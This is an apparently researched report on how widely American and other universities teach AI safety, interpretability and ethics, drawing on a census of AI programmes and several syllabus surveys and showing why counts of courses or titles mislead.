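The best evidence on requirements is a census of American AI programmes by Muzny and colleagues at Northeastern University. Their software searches for university websites, and a language model picks out the pages of computing departments and records what each programme requires. About a third of the initial links were wrong, so people checked them and found replacements. They also checked the type of every programme by hand before publishing their map of the programmes.

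By April 2026, the census covered 569 institutions, which produced 86% of American computer science graduates in 2023. Of these, 249 (44%) had at least one AI programme. These programmes included 73 majors and 89 minors. At the end of January, the software had found 62 majors. Users can submit corrections, so some of the 11 added majors may be older degrees that the software had missed, but Muzny and colleagues say that many programmes have appeared since they began the census.

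Departments of all sizes had AI programmes. About 52% of institutions with more than 100 computer science graduates a year had one, compared with 39% of medium-sized ones and 47% of those with fewer than 25 graduates.

Muzny and colleagues were able to analyse the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors. Of the majors, 92% require a general AI course, 77% a machine learning course and 37.9% (25 majors) a course in AI ethics. Of the minors, 78.2% require a general AI course and 24.1% (21 minors) an ethics course. The lower ethics figure for minors is not surprising, because the average minor requires only about six credits of AI courses, or about two courses. Fifty-nine of the minors require only one specific course.

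None of these figures measures the teaching of AI safety or interpretability, because the census has no separate category for either. It sorts AI courses into subjects such as machine learning, computer vision, robotics, and responsible or ethical AI, with a miscellaneous category for the rest. A required course on AI safety could be counted under ethics or miscellaneous. A course on interpretability would probably be counted as miscellaneous, and two weeks on testing within a machine learning course would not appear.

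The share of AI majors that require students to learn how models fail could therefore be lower than 37.9% if many of the 25 ethics courses discuss privacy law and philosophy without having students test models. It could also be higher, if many machine learning courses have students split their results by group or test on data from a later year. To find out, someone would have to read the syllabi of the required courses.

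The requirements also apply to few students so far. Muzny and colleagues cite a 2025 Stanford report that identified 19 American universities with bachelor's degrees in AI as of 2023, and 104 graduates. The number has surely grown, but most future programmers will still take an ordinary computer science degree. Muzny and colleagues did not analyse those degrees' requirements, and ABET does not require them to include AI.

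### What surveys of courses counted

Most of the course surveys began by looking for courses that already mentioned ethics, safety or generative AI. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what such courses contain than of how common safety teaching is.

Tan and colleagues looked at six international offerings and three Japanese ones in a scan they call "illustrative rather than exhaustive". Five of the international offerings are courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, and the sixth is training by BlueDot Impact, an organisation outside the university system. They recorded whether each offering included structured technical practice, such as attacking a model or replicating a paper. They marked three of the university courses as having substantial practice and those at Princeton and MIT as having little.

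The paper's text describes Princeton's course more favourably than its table does, as including coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers. The inconsistency is minor, but in a sample of five courses, reclassifying one raises the share with substantial practice from 60% to 80%.

*Educating the Next Generation of Ethical AI Practitioners* describes a wider search. Before designing a course on AI privacy at Georgia Tech, its authors reviewed courses that teach AI development at more than 40 universities. This was a sensible choice because students who take such courses are likely to build AI systems. The authors believe their course was the first in AI privacy engineering in the United States. Privacy violations are only one of the harms that safety courses cover, so this claim doesn't show how many universities teach about the others.

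Courses that cover ethics or harms are often meant for graduate students. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, collected 24 syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses, from 16 American institutions. They found most of the syllabi on public websites, and a request for more brought in very few, so the graduate share could partly reflect who puts syllabi online. A language model scored the syllabi on 20 criteria about fairness and inclusive teaching, such as whether the course aims mention algorithmic fairness. A course could score well without asking students to test a model.

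In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) looked more directly at whether courses connect harms to their technical causes. They started with three courses at their own university and added others from public collections, including a registry of 335 courses. They confirmed 16 as relevant and have so far studied six in depth.

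All six courses discussed harms such as bias and surveillance, which was a requirement for inclusion, but they did so in different ways. Courses with a lot of technical content often explained more clearly how a system causes harm, but paid less attention to communication and governance. Those with more social criticism often discussed harms at length without fully explaining how they arise. Technical and social content were most closely connected where a single case or project covered the system, its harms and the skills needed to deal with them. Six courses are too few to show how common each pattern is, but the result supports including safety exercises in technical assignments.

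### Courses on programming with AI

More students may learn about AI failures while using a coding assistant than in a course on AI safety. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (Geng, Shah and colleagues, 2026) identified 23 American courses that required students to use generative AI for graded software engineering work.

Twelve of these courses published their learning objectives, which were more often about building and evaluating software with AI than about recognising when AI is likely to fail. Six courses aimed to teach good practice in using AI tools, and five aimed to teach students to evaluate software or AI output. Only two included analysing the limitations of AI, and two included judging when to trust it. More courses may have taught these things, since a lecturer can teach something without listing it as an objective.

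The dates of the courses seem to show rapid growth:

| Term | Courses found |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 |
| Spring 2024 | 2 |
| Spring 2025 | 2 |
| Autumn 2025 | 8 |
| Spring 2026 | 9 |
| Autumn 2026 | 1 |

Some of this growth is probably real, but some may appear only because Geng and colleagues searched the web in March 2026. Universities take down old course pages, and a course that began in 2024 may appear only with its latest date. The website of Harvard's autumn 2025 course was already offline when Geng and colleagues wrote the paper. The single course found for autumn 2026 doesn't indicate a decline, because most universities had not yet published their autumn pages.

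### Evidence from outside the United States

Muzny and colleagues believe their review of AI programmes is the most comprehensive for any country. If they are right, no equally broad count exists for China, Britain or continental Europe, and comparisons between countries have to rely on smaller studies.

A 2024 comparison of AI majors at eight leading Chinese and American universities found that AI courses made up between 21% and 41% of the required courses. These percentages don't show whether any of that coursework concerns safety.

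The evidence for Britain and continental Europe comes mostly from individual courses. Oxford has taught AI safety, Edinburgh explainability and Saarland interpretability. The three courses were not chosen to be representative, and two of them were mainly for graduate students or working professionals.

Tan and colleagues found that Japanese courses tended to emphasise ethics and general knowledge of AI. For example, a short course on AI and social justice at the University of Tokyo covers hiring, law enforcement and healthcare through lectures, workshops and a paper. They conclude that systematic practice in testing models is less common in Japan than elsewhere. That may be true, but they compared two Japanese programmes and a group of seminars with some of the best-known safety courses in America, and an American course on social justice might look much like Tokyo's.

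Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026) examined 35 prominent computing programmes in Bangladesh and interviewed 59 students, teachers and industry workers for *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*. They found that AI ethics was almost entirely absent from teaching, even though it features prominently in government policy. They chose the programmes partly for their ranking and their work on AI, so less prominent programmes probably teach even less AI ethics. They also found outdated courses, too little computing power and few opportunities for teachers to update their skills. A department with these problems would find the exercises that need only a spreadsheet or a laptop more practical than a course on large models.

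### Enrolment and demand

In 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that AI classes were filling up while enrolment in computer science was falling. The share of computer science students who learn about AI safety can therefore rise even if the number does not. For example, if 60 students a year take a safety elective and the number of computer science graduates falls from 300 to 240, the share who have taken it rises from 20% to 25%. If the missing 60 students moved to an AI degree, what they learn about failures depends on that degree's requirements.

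Stanford's interpretability course and Harvard's safety seminar had more applicants than places, so a new elective at a similar university would probably attract students. This is weaker evidence about a typical department, and applying to a course takes far less commitment than finishing it.

Students who worry about AI won't necessarily take courses on testing it. Tan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2021 survey of Japanese students' moral concerns about AI, in which 58% named unemployment and only 3% named mistakes by AI systems. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the answers might be different now. A lecturer who expects concern about AI to fill a safety elective should first ask students what worries them.

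New programmes in AI security are another sign of growth, though they are not always about AI safety in the sense used here. At the University of Texas at San Antonio, for example, students will mostly look for security holes in AI-generated code.

### Training outside degrees

Students whose departments teach nothing about AI safety can still learn about it elsewhere. BlueDot Impact runs mentored groups on alignment and on governance, in which participants read, give each other feedback and work on projects. Tan and colleagues note that the amount of practical technical work depends on the track. Student groups also run non-credit reading courses and fellowships.

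These programmes also reach people who have already graduated. But participants choose to apply, so the training adds little to what the typical computer science graduate knows. Tan and colleagues counted these programmes together with university courses, so their count is a better measure of where someone can learn the subject than of how degrees have changed.

The same student may also appear in several totals. Someone who takes a student-run course at Berkeley, then joins a BlueDot group and later wins a fellowship would count as three participants.

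### The supply of teachers

Even Stanford lacked the staff to meet demand for its interpretability course, and smaller departments will probably find staffing one harder. Many universities offer only a few AI courses of any kind. Muzny and colleagues cite a 2024 thesis that sampled 80 research universities in the United States and Canada and found that the most common number of AI courses was three.

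Once hired, a teacher still has to keep up with the field. *Educating the Next Generation of Ethical AI Practitioners* lists rapid changes in AI and the law among the difficulties of teaching the Georgia Tech course, along with access to computers that can run AI models and differences in students' preparation. The CS2023 chapter warns that its AI topics were current only in 2023 and that teachers have to decide which later advances to include.

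The shortage of lecturers limits electives much more than short modules. Suppose a department has 250 graduates a year and can teach a safety elective to 30 students at a time. To reach everyone, it would have to run the 42-hour elective nine times a year, for a total of 378 class hours. A three-hour module in a required course, taught to two large groups, would take six hours. Students would learn much less from the module, but one lecturer could teach it alongside other courses. Nobody seems to have counted how many lecturers could teach the elective or the module.

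### Why course titles are a poor measure

Suppose the same department had one safety elective with 30 places in 2024 and has three of that size in 2026. Graduate students take a third of the places in both years, which leaves 20 for undergraduates in 2024 and 60 in 2026. If 15 undergraduates take two of the electives in 2026, 45 people fill those 60 places. The number of electives has tripled, but the share of the 250 graduating undergraduates who have taken one has slightly more than doubled, from 8% to 18%.

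Course titles can also change without the content changing. A department might rename a course on machine learning security "AI Safety" to attract students. A software engineering lecturer might instead add three hours on testing models and keep the old title. All the department's students would then learn something about AI failures, but the change would not appear in a search of the course catalogue.

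Counting universities instead of courses causes a similar problem, as three invented universities show:

| University | Graduates a year | Safety teaching | Graduates who receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Four electives | 60 |
| B | 100 | A module in a required course | 100 |
| C | 50 | None | 0 |

Two of the three universities (67%) teach AI safety. Only 160 of their 550 graduates (29%) learn any, and only the 100 at University B (18%) were required to. A newspaper could accurately report any of these percentages as the share that "teach" or "learn" AI safety. University A would look the most active in a list of courses, but University B reaches more students with a single module.

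A better count would start with the courses that ordinary computer science students have to take. Researchers could draw a random sample of 100 required courses in machine learning or software engineering, ask the instructors for syllabi and assignments, and record whether the graded work includes testing a model for failures. If 20 of the 100 courses included such a task, the 95% interval for all such required courses would run from about 12% to 28%. Researchers could then weight each course by its enrolment to estimate how many students do the work. Muzny and colleagues already plan to collect more detailed course data, and they update their census about once a term, so they could add categories for safety and interpretability and repeat the count.
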